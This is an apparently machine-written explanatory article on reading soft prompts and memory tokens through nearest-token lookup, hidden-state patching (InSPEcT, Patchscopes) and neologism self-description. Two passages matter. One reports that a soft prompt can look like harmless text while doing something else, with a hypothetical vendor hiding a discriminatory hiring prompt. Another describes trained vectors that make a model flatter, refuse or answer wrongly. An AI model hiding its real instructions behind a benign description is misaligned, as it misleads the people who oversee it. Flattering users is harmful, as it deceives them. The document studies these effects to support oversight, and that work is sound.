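# Asking a language model to describe soft prompts and memory tokens in words

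## What soft prompts and memory tokens are, and why they cannot be read directly

A soft prompt is a short series of vectors (lists of numbers) that steers a language model much as a written instruction would, although none of the vectors stands for a word. A memory token is a vector, or a slot holding vectors, that stores a longer text in compressed form so that a model can use it later without processing the whole text again. Both take little storage and are easy to swap in and out, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at the numbers. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to interpret these vectors by giving them to the host model, the model that normally reads them, and asking it to describe them in words. Most of their evidence comes from open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by the standards of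 2026.

### From tokens to hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. The number of values in an embedding is the model's width, often a few thousand.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a new vector for every token position, called a hidden state, from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. The embedding of "bank" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden state ten layers up can differ depending on whether "river" came before it. The model uses the last hidden state to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token.

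Only the lookup table ties the input to words. The layers above it accept any vector of the right width, even one that didn't come from the table. Soft prompts and memory tokens both depend on this.

### Measuring the fit between two behaviours

The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, so a lower loss means a better fit. This compares a model with a text. To compare a model with another model, or with itself under a different prompt, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities p and q it is

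D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)],

with the sum running over every token y in the vocabulary. It is zero when p and q agree exactly, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that p favours.

If p generated the text, the expected loss of q on it equals the entropy of p plus D(p‖q). The entropy is the expected loss of p itself, which is the lowest expected loss any q can have. For example, if p gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and q gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.325, the divergence is 0.368, and the expected loss is their sum, 0.693.

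Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) build a method on this identity in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in its system prompt (the instruction that precedes the user's message) to love a certain animal, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then measured the same model's loss on those sequences. Averaged over four animals, the loss was 0.410 with the original prompt and 0.523 with an empty one. The difference of 0.113 approximates the KL divergence between the prompted and unprompted behaviour; it is not exact because they filtered the sequences and had a finite sample. When an experiment "closes 97% of the KL divergence", 3% of the divergence measured with no prompt remains.

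### Prompt tuning

The standard way to make a soft prompt comes from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They freeze every weight in a trained model and create a handful of new vectors as wide as the model's embeddings. The vectors start as random numbers, copies of ordinary word embeddings, or embeddings of the answers the task allows. They go in front of the embedded input, so a prompt of p vectors and a text of n tokens reach the first layer as a single matrix of p + n rows.

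The model then processes a batch of examples, and the loss measures how badly it predicted the right answers. Backpropagation computes whether slightly raising each number in the new vectors would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Lester and colleagues repeat this for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each and keep only the vectors.

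The resulting prompt is tiny. For T5-XXL, a model of 11 billion parameters, five vectors have 20,480 trainable values in total, which implies a width of 4,096. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) uses 20 vectors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which comes to 81,920 values at the same width. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched retraining the whole of T5-XXL on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. A prompt can also be trained to match another model's behaviour, with the KL divergence replacing the loss on examples. Neither objective rewards a vector for lying near a word's vector or for meaning anything to a reader.

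Memory tokens, unlike soft prompts, are made by compressing a text. *When Less is More* (2026) formally describes the usual setup, in which a compressor turns a text of L tokens into M vectors, with M much smaller than L, and a second model, the decoder, uses those vectors in place of the text. The vectors may enter the decoder where embeddings normally go, or they may sit in the stored internal states of its layers. *LatentPress* (2026) takes the first approach, turning conversation histories and long documents into memory tokens for a frozen model. The source text matters for description because anyone who kept it can check a description against it, whereas a soft prompt trained by gradient descent on thousands of examples never had a wording to recover.

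### Nearest-token reading

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest, usually by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Lester and colleagues looked up the words nearest to the vectors in their own prompts, with mixed results. The five words nearest to a single vector often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors did not produce such groups. Prompts for a yes-or-no question set with many science questions had words like "science" and "technology" nearby. But the words made little sense when read in order as a sentence.

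A more recent example, from the blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), is even harder to read. It is a prompt of four vectors that makes Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer concisely. The prompt works, closing 97% of the KL divergence from the same model under the written instruction "Be concise." Its nearest words are "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became". The cosine similarities are all near 0.09, an angle of about 85 degrees, so "nearest" means very little here, and no one could tell from these words that the prompt makes the model concise.

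Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that replacing the trained vectors with the nearest words loses all of the performance gain. They suggest two reasons. Word embeddings are very sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a trained vector is probably far from all of them. The model was also trained only on word embeddings, so its behaviour may change abruptly in the gaps between them.

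A vector can also hold more information than a token. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) works out the limits for vectors that carry the output of an agent's tools. A token from a vocabulary of size V holds at most log₂V bits, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 130,000. A vector with d usable coordinates, each with B distinguishable values, holds up to d · log₂B bits, so a hundred usable coordinates with four values each could hold 200 bits. How much of this capacity a trained vector uses is unknown, but replacing its thousands of numbers with the nearest token can clearly discard a lot of information.

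### Why being near a word proves little

Nearest-token reading works only if a soft vector lies near some word and if vectors near a word affect the model as that word does. Two findings from a few years ago count against these assumptions.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the tokens nearest to a soft prompt reflect its effect. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on five text-classification datasets, adding to the usual loss a penalty for distance from the embeddings of a text chosen beforehand. They used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus. On four of the five datasets, the nearest-token reading of the trained prompt reproduced the chosen text almost word for word, with an average overlap of 94% or more, and accuracy fell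 by 2% or less. On the fifth, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. One prompt reads as a C++ function that clamps a number to a range, but with it the model sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as with an unconstrained prompt.

Moving the prompts closer to a true definition of the task reduced accuracy by around 1.5%, about the same as moving them closer to irrelevant text.

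Khashabi and colleagues offer a partly geometric explanation. Each word is surrounded by a region of points closer to it than to any other word, and the infinitely many vectors in that region are all read as that word. Because the vectors enter below the first layer, every later layer can build on the small differences between them, so two vectors with the same nearest word can produce quite different behaviour. The loss in accuracy also shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. This gives no reason to expect that larger models will solve the problem, though extrapolating far beyond GPT-2 is uncertain.

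The experimenters pushed these prompts close to irrelevant texts, so the result does not show where ordinary training leads. It does show that a prompt's nearest words, even when they are readable and look sensible, are not evidence about what the prompt does.

In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary training puts soft prompts in regions of the embedding space apart from those that contain natural language. If so, there is usually no nearby word to read off, as in the "London" example. However, in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024) trained 20-vector prompts on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from various starting points, and found that where the vectors ended up depended strongly on the starting values and the learning rate. Some finished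 among the word embeddings and others far outside them. The prompts worked equally well, although the distant ones took longer to train. I don't think these results make nearest-token reading reliable.

A vector's position after training depends partly on where it started. This fits an observation by Lester and colleagues that a vector that started as the embedding of an answer label often still had that label among its nearest words at the end of training.

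Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, add that the method reads each vector separately, which assumes that every vector has a meaning of its own. If a prompt's effect depended on several vectors together, the method would miss it, even if each vector exactly matched a word's embedding.

Nearest-token reading can be right. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that, in soft prompts for a model that handles both images and text, replacing each trained vector with its nearest word or image patch kept most of the benefit. It took this replacement experiment to show that the reading was right.

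### Letting the host model do the reading

The host model already turns these vectors into behaviour by processing them together through all of its layers. Instead of measuring distances, one can use that same processing to have the model describe the vectors. Ramati and colleagues copy the hidden states that a soft prompt produces into a second run of the model, at a point where the text calls for a task description. Another option is to leave the vector in the input and ask the model a question about it. Both methods produce fluent sentences of any length, and neither requires matching each vector to a single word.

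Because a language model is fluent, it will produce a likely-sounding answer whether or not that answer comes from the vector. Kongsomjit and colleagues applied the copying method to a soft prompt for sorting sentences by musical instrument (drum, piano, violin, flute or guitar). The output included "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe". This description is plausible, since it is grammatical and looks like part of a prompt, but it is not faithful, since it is false of what the vectors make the model do. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem, with the model often producing a stock line such as "You are a helpful assistant".

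Patel and colleagues similarly distinguish scrutability, whether a person can make sense of the text, from faithfulness, whether the text captures the soft prompt. They propose measuring faithfulness by the distance between the vectors and the words, the difference in the model's outputs, or the difference in task performance. The distance measure looks weak after the waywardness result, since a soft prompt can be very close to a text and do something else. The other two measures compare behaviour, which a faithful description has to get right.

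The distinction matters to anyone who must oversee a system whose instructions or memory exist only as vectors. Such systems are being built. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026), for example, describes a design that stores one vector per item and discards the original. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a vendor that ranks job applicants with a soft prompt that disfavours a minority, but shows customers a harmless description of it. A customer who trusted that description would be worse off than one who had no description.

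Even a faithful description may cover only part of what a vector does. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) studies soft prompts that align a model's ratings with human ones. These prompts seem to mix knowledge of the task, calibration to the rating scale and the habits of particular annotators. The experiments could not separate these components, so the evidence does not support a one-line description of such a prompt.

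A description can also be accurate without having the same effect on the model as the vector. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a soft prompt to make a GPT-OSS model imitate a version of itself that had been trained further in mathematics. The prompt closed 86.8% of the KL gap between the two, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions meant to do the same closed at most 2.1%.

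## Patching a soft prompt into a request for a description

The copying method that Ramati and colleagues apply to soft prompts comes from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). It takes a hidden state from one run of a language model and inserts it into a second run on a different text, which the experimenter writes so that a natural continuation would describe whatever the hidden state represents. The model needs no extra training. The method was first used on hidden states from ordinary text, where it is easiest to follow because one can compare the description with the text. It is still a standard tool, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, has a section on it.

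### One run, step by step

Four choices pick out the hidden state to read: a source prompt S, a position i in that prompt, a model M and a layer ℓ. Write h(i, ℓ) for the vector that M computes at position i after layer ℓ. Four matching choices fix where the vector goes: a target prompt T, a position i*, a model M* and a layer ℓ*. A mapping f converts a vector of the first model into one that fits the second. The patching operation is

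h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ)),

where h* stands for the hidden states in the run on T, and the arrow means that the vector on the right overwrites the one on the left. M and M* are usually the same model, and f then usually leaves the vector unchanged. If the models differ, someone has to fit f first, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did when they read a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model with its 13-billion-parameter sibling.

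One of their experiments tests whether a model's hidden state for a country is enough to get the country's largest city out of it. A single run goes like this:

1. Run GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on a passage that mentions the United States, and save the hidden state at the token "States" after layer ℓ.
2. Apply f, which here does nothing.
3. Run GPT-J on the target prompt "The largest city in x", where x is a placeholder, up to layer ℓ*.
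4. Overwrite the hidden state at x with the saved vector, continue through the remaining layers, and let the model generate up to 20 tokens.

The run succeeds if "New York City" appears among those tokens.

After the transfer, the model has no access to the rest of the source passage, so it can get information from the passage only through that one vector. The vector may not contain the answer, though, because the layers above ℓ* can add knowledge. A vector that merely identifies the country might be enough for the model to supply "New York City". Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the vector with the help of the later layers.

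In another of their examples, they ran a Vicuna model on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and patched the hidden state of its last token into a prompt that lists other names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor". With the vector from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom, which fits "Wales" alone. With the vector from layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with the one from layer 6, it named Diana herself. By layer 5, the vector evidently contained information from the earlier words of the name. The layer 6 description also gave the years of Diana's birth and death and mentioned her humanitarian work, none of which was in the source prompt. The model added these details from memory, and the output alone doesn't show whether it did so before or after the transfer.

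Patching at layer ℓ* also has a technical problem, because it replaces the placeholder's hidden state only from that layer on. In the layers below, the position still holds an ordinary "x", which the tokens generated afterwards can draw on. With the name "Paris Hilton", the output from layer 7 upwards no longer described a person but explained that x is a placeholder or a variable. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

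Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time, but their target prompt asks the model to summarise a message rather than continue a pattern. They insert the vector at five copies of the placeholder, always at layer 3 of the same model. To separate output words that depend on the vector from those that follow from the preceding words, they also give each word a relevancy score, which is its probability with the vector in place minus its probability without it.

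### When the source is a soft prompt

A soft prompt has no sentence around it, so S is just the n trained vectors. Leaving out the text that would normally follow them, such as a film review or a news article, doesn't change their hidden states, because a hidden state depends only on its own position and earlier ones.

Choosing the position is harder. For a name like Diana's, one patch was enough because earlier research had shown that models gather information about the whole name at its last token. Nobody knows in advance which vectors of a soft prompt matter, or whether the effect depends on several together, so all n hidden states have to be patched at once. Running the vectors through a few layers first also lets them mix, so the hidden state of the fifth vector can contain information from the first four. Unlike nearest-token reading, this method doesn't assume that each vector has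 its own meaning.

Patching still gives the model less information about the soft prompt than it normally has. In ordinary use, the model can draw on the prompt's hidden states at every layer as it processes the text that follows. In the patched run, it has placeholders below layer ℓ* and a copy from a single source layer at ℓ*. If part of the prompt's effect passes to the text at some other layer, the description may omit it.

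The model may not be able to put soft prompt vectors into words, since their training never required it. Ramati and colleagues note that the vectors may lie in a compressed space that serves the task but is otherwise opaque. There is also no original wording to check a description against. The closest substitute is a description of the task, but a prompt may have learned something other than the task its trainers intended.

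### How InSPEcT works

Ramati and colleagues call their version InSPEcT, short for "Inspecting Soft Prompts by Eliciting Task descriptions". Its target prompt is a list of classification tasks, each with its possible answers, and the entry after the last separator consists of placeholders:

description: class, class | description: class, class, class | x x x x x x x

There are n placeholders, one for each vector in the soft prompt. The listed tasks include "Identify the political leaning of a text or author: left or right" and others about emotions, spam and the genre of a book. The soft prompts under study perform none of these tasks. The n hidden states from layer ℓ of the source run replace those of the placeholders at layer ℓ* of the target run, and the model continues the text. If it treats the patched vectors as representing a task, it should follow the pattern and write that task with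 its classes.

The experiments cover five tasks. SST-2 sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and SST-5 sorts them into five grades from terrible to great. AG News sorts news articles into world, sports, business and technology, Subj separates subjective from objective sentences, and TREC sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The first version of the paper used the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Ramati and colleagues later added a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion.

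For each task, they trained three soft prompts at each of four lengths (7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors), each from a different random starting point. They saved copies throughout training so that they could also describe partly trained prompts. Because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, they read every soft prompt with three target prompts containing different example tasks and averaged the scores.

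Each description got two scores. Class Rate is the share of the task's class labels that appear in the description, so a description of SST-2 that contains "positive" but not "negative" gets 0.5. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words two texts share. A description's ROUGE-1 score is the highest it got against 8 to 10 correct descriptions of the task, after common words such as "the" were removed.

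Both measures are lenient. Class Rate doesn't penalize extra labels, so one output that listed "World", "Business", "Technology" and "Sports" among topics such as gadgets, fashion and travel would score a perfect 1.0 on AG News. ROUGE-1 agreed fairly well with human judgment, with a rank correlation of 0.66 when four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4. But of the 36 descriptions that scored 0.8 or more on ROUGE-1, the students gave 18 a rating of 2 and only 4 the top rating.

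### What the descriptions looked like

The best descriptions Ramati and colleagues obtained had a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9 and included all the class labels. A prompt of 14 vectors for SST-2 yielded "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", which is as good as a one-line description by a person. Others were rougher, such as "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" for AG News. Ramati and colleagues left TREC out of their results because its prompts had low accuracy and gave poor descriptions.

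Averaged over many prompts, both scores rose with the soft prompt's accuracy on its task, and longer prompts gave better descriptions than shorter ones. All three models showed these trends, though in Llama 3 the scores dipped slightly among the most accurate prompts, probably because of those with only 7 vectors. Ramati and colleagues suggest that each vector in a longer prompt has to encode fewer features of the task. Longer prompts may also do better because 56 patched positions influence the output more than 7 do, and the experiments do not separate these two explanations.

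Class Rate may rise with accuracy because the descriptions reflect what the prompt does, but training could also produce this link. Training adjusts a soft prompt to make label words such as "positive" and "negative" more likely. This improves accuracy, and it may also make those words appear in any text the model writes after the patch. Class Rate would then rise with accuracy even if the prompt conveyed nothing else about sentiment. Full sentences that name the task are therefore better evidence than lists of labels.

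The content of the descriptions could also come from the example tasks in the target prompt. To check, Ramati and colleagues tried an empty target prompt and one with the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". The outputs still contained correct labels, and one described a favourable film review at length, although the soft prompt came with no review. So at least some of the words depend on the patched vectors. But the outputs were messy and varied in format, so the main experiments use example tasks.

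When the vectors have little effect, the model can copy the examples in the target prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues got an output about Shakespeare and Marlowe from their musical-instrument prompt. Its wording came from the target prompt, since it repeats one of InSPEcT's example tasks almost word for word.

A description that includes every label can also be a poor instruction. Ramati and colleagues used some accurate descriptions as ordinary written prompts. Accuracy fell from 90% with the soft prompt to 75% with the description on SST-2, from 96% to 62% on Subj, and from 95% to 8.4% on AG News. Random guessing among the four AG News labels would give 25%, so the model probably didn't answer with a label at all. The description listed "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment" but included no instruction to choose one. Ramati and colleagues don't offer their descriptions as replacements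 for soft prompts, and the figures don't show how much of the loss is due to format and how much to missing content.

On SST-5, the soft prompts reached only 50% to 60% accuracy, and their descriptions often listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the prompts had failed to learn all five grades. In support, they show that with such prompts the model labelled 50.1% of the terrible reviews "bad" and 43.1% "terrible". The descriptions do point to a real weakness. But a prompt that produces "terrible" that often has plainly learned the label, so a description that leaves it out isn't faithful, though it may be useful for finding errors.

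### Shortcuts learned from SNLI

It would be more useful to learn something about a soft prompt that its trainers did not already know. Ramati and colleagues tried this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI are known to predict the answer. For instance, negations are unusually common in certain classes, so a model can do well by noticing them without comparing the sentences.

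They trained 10 prompts of 14 vectors each for 8 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a copy after every epoch. This time the target prompt was the direct question "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task", followed by the placeholders. They counted how often the outputs contained the words that earlier research had found most misleading in SNLI, five for each class. For comparison, they also counted the ten most frequent words in all the outputs and ten random words from those outputs. All counts were relative to the output for the same prompt before training. The misleading words became more frequent early in training, while the comparison words became slightly rarer.

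They then tested whether the prompts made the model rely on these words. For each saved prompt and each misleading word, they took the examples containing the word and measured bias as how often the model predicted the associated class minus how often that class was correct. For example, if the model predicts implication for 70% of the examples with "outside" and implication is correct for 65% of those examples, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the prompt's description contained the word and centred on zero when it did not. A sign test, which checks how consistently a difference goes in one direction, gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

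That p-value overstates the evidence because a sign test treats each case as independent. Ten prompts, eight epochs and fifteen words make up to 1,200 cases, but they come from only ten training runs. Successive copies of the same prompt resemble each other, and so do the words within one output. I would trust the direction of the result more than its exact p-value.

A correlation of this kind shows that the words in the descriptions carry some information about how the prompt behaves. It doesn't show that the prompt uses those words. Training a prompt on SNLI could separately make the model more likely to write words typical of SNLI and make its predictions more biased. Neither comparison group rules this out, because neither consists of words that are typical of SNLI but harmless. One could test this by retraining the prompts on data in which a particular word no longer gives the answer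 away, and checking whether that word disappears from the descriptions. Ramati and colleagues propose a causal test in which one edits a description, turns it back into a soft prompt and measures the change in behaviour.

The correlation may be enough for someone debugging a soft prompt. A suspicious word in a description is a reason to test the predictions on examples that contain it, and the test takes little effort.

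### How each paper chose its layers

Patching requires choosing a source layer and a target layer, and the output depends heavily on both. For hidden states of ordinary text, Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured the success rate for every pair of layers. Early to middle layers worked best for both source and target. They suggest that late source layers do worse because the hidden states there have shifted towards predicting the next token, and that late target layers do worse because of placeholder contamination.

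Their headline scores, however, combine results from many pairs of source and target layers. In the experiment on facts about countries, companies and other subjects, an answer counted as correct if any target layer produced it, and the score was averaged over source layers. They compared this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states, which gets one answer per source layer. Patching was significantly better on 6 of 12 tasks. Extra attempts are unlikely to explain some of these results. Patching named a company's chief executive correctly 47.8% of the time, against 5.0% for the probe, and a model would rarely produce the right name by luck. Patching's lead of 91.9% to 73.8% on whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas is less convincing, because there are only a few likely answers and the model had one attempt per target layer. In a further experiment on two-step questions,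 an answer counted as correct if any pair of source and target layers produced it.

It is unclear how the source and target layers were chosen for InSPEcT. In the first version of the paper, Ramati and colleagues write only that they patch from "some layer" into another, and the published version gives no rule for choosing the pair either. Its appendix lists the layers for the nine example outputs from the empty and filler target prompts, and all nine pairs are different. One goes from layer 6 to layer 13, another from layer 22 to layer 8. This suggests that they tried many pairs and picked good examples afterwards, which is reasonable for illustrations. It is not known whether the averages over many prompts also involved picking the best pair.

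### The 2026 retest

Kongsomjit and colleagues had to choose a source layer and a target layer when they used InSPEcT as a baseline for their own translator model, which they trained to read soft prompts. They found no recommended pair in the InSPEcT paper or code, so they tried all of them. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 32 possible source layers and 32 possible target layers, counting the embedding layer but not the last layer, which makes 1,024 pairs. Most pairs produced nonsense. The search took about 25 minutes per task on a single A100 GPU.

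For the five original tasks, they searched for the pair with the best scores. In the table below, recall is the same as Class Rate. The F1 score combines recall with precision, so it penalises irrelevant words.

| Task | Number of labels | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Subj | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AG News | 4 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| TREC | 6 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

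Recall was perfect on three of the five tasks, which broadly confirms the original finding, but the outputs are less impressive. The output for Subj is a request for the tone of a text, with "formal" and "informal" as options alongside the two correct labels. The output for AG News contains the label "world" only as a figure of speech, in "the world of business" and "the world of sports".

Kongsomjit and colleagues then generated 5,500 small datasets for new tasks, each with five closely related labels, such as five musical instruments or five kinds of medicine. Searching for the best pair of layers for each dataset would have taken about 95 days, so they searched on the first 50 training examples and used the pair with the best average score for all the test datasets. That pair moved the hidden states from layer 27 to the embedding layer, and both recall and F1 were 0. For example, a soft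 prompt for telling antibiotics from painkillers and other medicines produced a remark about a grammar-checking website.

A second collection contained varied language tasks with written instructions. The best pair's descriptions of these tasks had little in common with the true instructions, scoring 0.143 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap between words in the same order. Used as prompts, the descriptions achieved about 13% of the soft prompts' performance, and only about 47% of them did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task.

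These results come from a team with a competing method, so it is fair to ask whether the comparison was even. The team trained its new soft prompts on 400 sentences per dataset, which at its settings means about 250 steps of gradient descent, whereas Ramati and colleagues had between 5,400 and 50,000 examples per task and used higher learning rates. Even with less training data, the new prompts contained information about their tasks, since they reached an average accuracy of about 74% with five labels and the translator recovered 80% of the labels from prompts of this kind. Patching with that layer pair did not extract this information.

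The translator's results also cast doubt on the link between accuracy and good descriptions. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most of its descriptions of prompts with less than 50% accuracy still scored well on recall and F1. They suggest that such a prompt may encode the right task while a model of this size fails to carry it out. If so, the trend that Ramati and colleagues found may partly result from patching, which might need a strong prompt to produce readable text.

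### Picking the best description with the answer in hand

In the retest on the original tasks, the search compared each layer pair's output with the correct labels for the task under study. On the new classification tasks, the pair was fixed before the test. Only the second procedure resembles the situation of someone trying to find out what an unknown soft prompt does.

The first procedure can produce good scores from very little. Suppose that a soft prompt has no influence on the output, and that each layer pair has a small chance q of yielding an acceptable description anyway. If the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,024 succeeds is

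1 − (1 − q)^1024.

If q is 0.1%, the chance is already 64%, and if q is 0.3%, it is 95%. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar outputs, so there are fewer than 1,024 independent attempts. With 100 independent attempts, q would still only have to be 1% for a 63% chance and 3% for a 95% chance.

The size of q depends on the task. The target prompt in InSPEcT is a list of text-classification tasks, and a model that continues such a list may well come up with sentiment, with "positive" and "negative" as the classes, whatever the vectors contain. A perfect score for SST-2 after a search is therefore weak evidence. Hardly any continuation would list five particular kinds of medicine by chance, so success on that task would be strong evidence. The scores in the table fall as the labels become more numerous and less predictable. Lucky hits would produce this pattern, but so would patching that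 works if some tasks are simply harder, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

The trend with accuracy is better evidence for InSPEcT than any single impressive description, provided that the layers were not chosen to suit the fully trained prompts. Selection inflates scores, but if the same search is run on every saved copy of a soft prompt, it raises the scores of the untrained copies too, so an increase during training would need another explanation. The SNLI study also has a baseline from before training, which gives it some protection against selection effects.

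A direct check would be to run the whole search on soft prompts with random values and report the best description for each task. The difference between the best scores from trained and random prompts would show how much the trained vectors contribute. If the best of 1,024 outputs from random vectors scores almost as well on SST-2 as the best from a trained prompt, that contribution is small.

Even if the margin were large, a user who doesn't know the task would get 1,024 descriptions, most of them nonsense, and might find several fluent ones that contradict each other. Choosing between them with this search requires the answer, so the user would need another criterion, based only on the soft prompt's behaviour or on agreement among the descriptions. Fixing one layer pair in advance avoids the choice, but this recovered none of the labels on the new classification tasks.

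## Asking the model about a vector in its own input

Patching requires choosing layers, and most choices produce nonsense. It is simpler to leave the trained vector at the input, where an ordinary word would go, and ask the host model what it means. The vector passes through every layer as it does in normal use, so there are no layers to choose and no leftover placeholder that the model might describe by mistake. The drawback is that the vector keeps affecting the model while the model writes its answer.

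### Teaching a model a new word

The most detailed test of this method is in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). Hewitt and colleagues add a neologism, or newly coined word, to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and train only the word's embedding. The model can read the new word but can't write it. The embedding is a soft prompt of one vector, except that it always sits inside a sentence. Each training question ends with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and comes with an answer that shows the intended behaviour.

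They trained one word for each of seven behaviours: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. To get the training answers, they gave a stronger model 700 questions with an added instruction such as "Be as concise as possible" and sampled three answers to each. Each vector started as a copy of the embedding of "accurate" or "single", which they chose as neutral words.

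Every example also includes a rejected answer in the model's usual style. If a(y) is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer y, the loss for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r is

L = −log σ(β[a(c) − a(r)]) − log σ(β · a(c)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model comes to prefer c over r, and also when c becomes more likely outright. With an ordinary likelihood loss, the vectors worked less well, especially the one for "like".

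The score for each word is the share of a gap that it closes:

(score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score).

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers average 42.9 sentences, the single-sentence training answers average 1.2, and Gemma's answers with the new word average 1.9. The word therefore closes 98% of the gap between the ordinary and training answers (41.0 of 41.7 sentences). Flattery, refusals and wrong answers are hard to count, so Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each answer for these from 1 to 10. The seven words closed 92% of the gap on average.

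### Twelve questions and the plug-in test

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to define the new word, although the training examples contain no definition of it. In a questionnaire, they asked for five synonyms, a description of responses the word applies to, the tone the model would use, and an instruction that would cause the behaviour. They worded each request in three ways and ended every question with "Give me a ___ answer", as in training. They also wrote the first words of each reply, such as "Okay, ___ responses are characterized by", so that Gemma had to continue with a description.

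Some of Gemma's descriptions were right. It said that single-sentence responses were self-contained sentences "expressed in exactly one sentence", and that wrong answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A fluent model could also have made up such answers, so Hewitt and colleagues introduced the plug-in test. They replace the vector with the description and measure how much of the gap it closes. With a synonym, the prompt becomes something like "Give me an exact answer". For each long description, Gemini 2.5 Flash read Gemma's twelve answers, along with Gemma's answers to almost the same questions without the new word, and condensed them into one instruction.

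| Behaviour | Starting word | Vector | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | −1% (detailed) |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | 36% (exact) |
| Single sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) |
| Frequent "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 2% (solitary) |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 17% (unmatched) |
| Refusals | single | 95% | 76% | 23% (ineffective) |
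| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | 13% (small) |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions do nearly as well as the vectors, so they contain useful information. On five of the behaviours, they close 87% of the gap on average, compared with 46% when Hewitt and colleagues instead showed Gemma ten worked examples of the behaviour.

But a high score does not always mean that the description is right. The description for wrong answers tells the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. The training answers came from a different instruction, which was to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. A judge that rates only wrongness gives both kinds of answer high marks, which is how a description can score 127%.

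### Describing a behaviour and displaying it

Gemini's part in the long descriptions makes it hard to tell how much Gemma could describe by itself, most clearly in the case of flattery. Asked what such responses are like, Gemma called them almost robotic and overly formal in one answer, and clever and playful ways of avoiding a direct reply in the other two. None of the three mentions praising the user. Gemma came closer when asked about tone, promising warmth and admiration, but it also flattered the user outright, with phrases such as "You're clearly a sharp thinker". Gemini's summary, an instruction to open with a warm compliment about the user's intelligence, closes the whole gap, but Gemini could have worked this out from the compliments alone.

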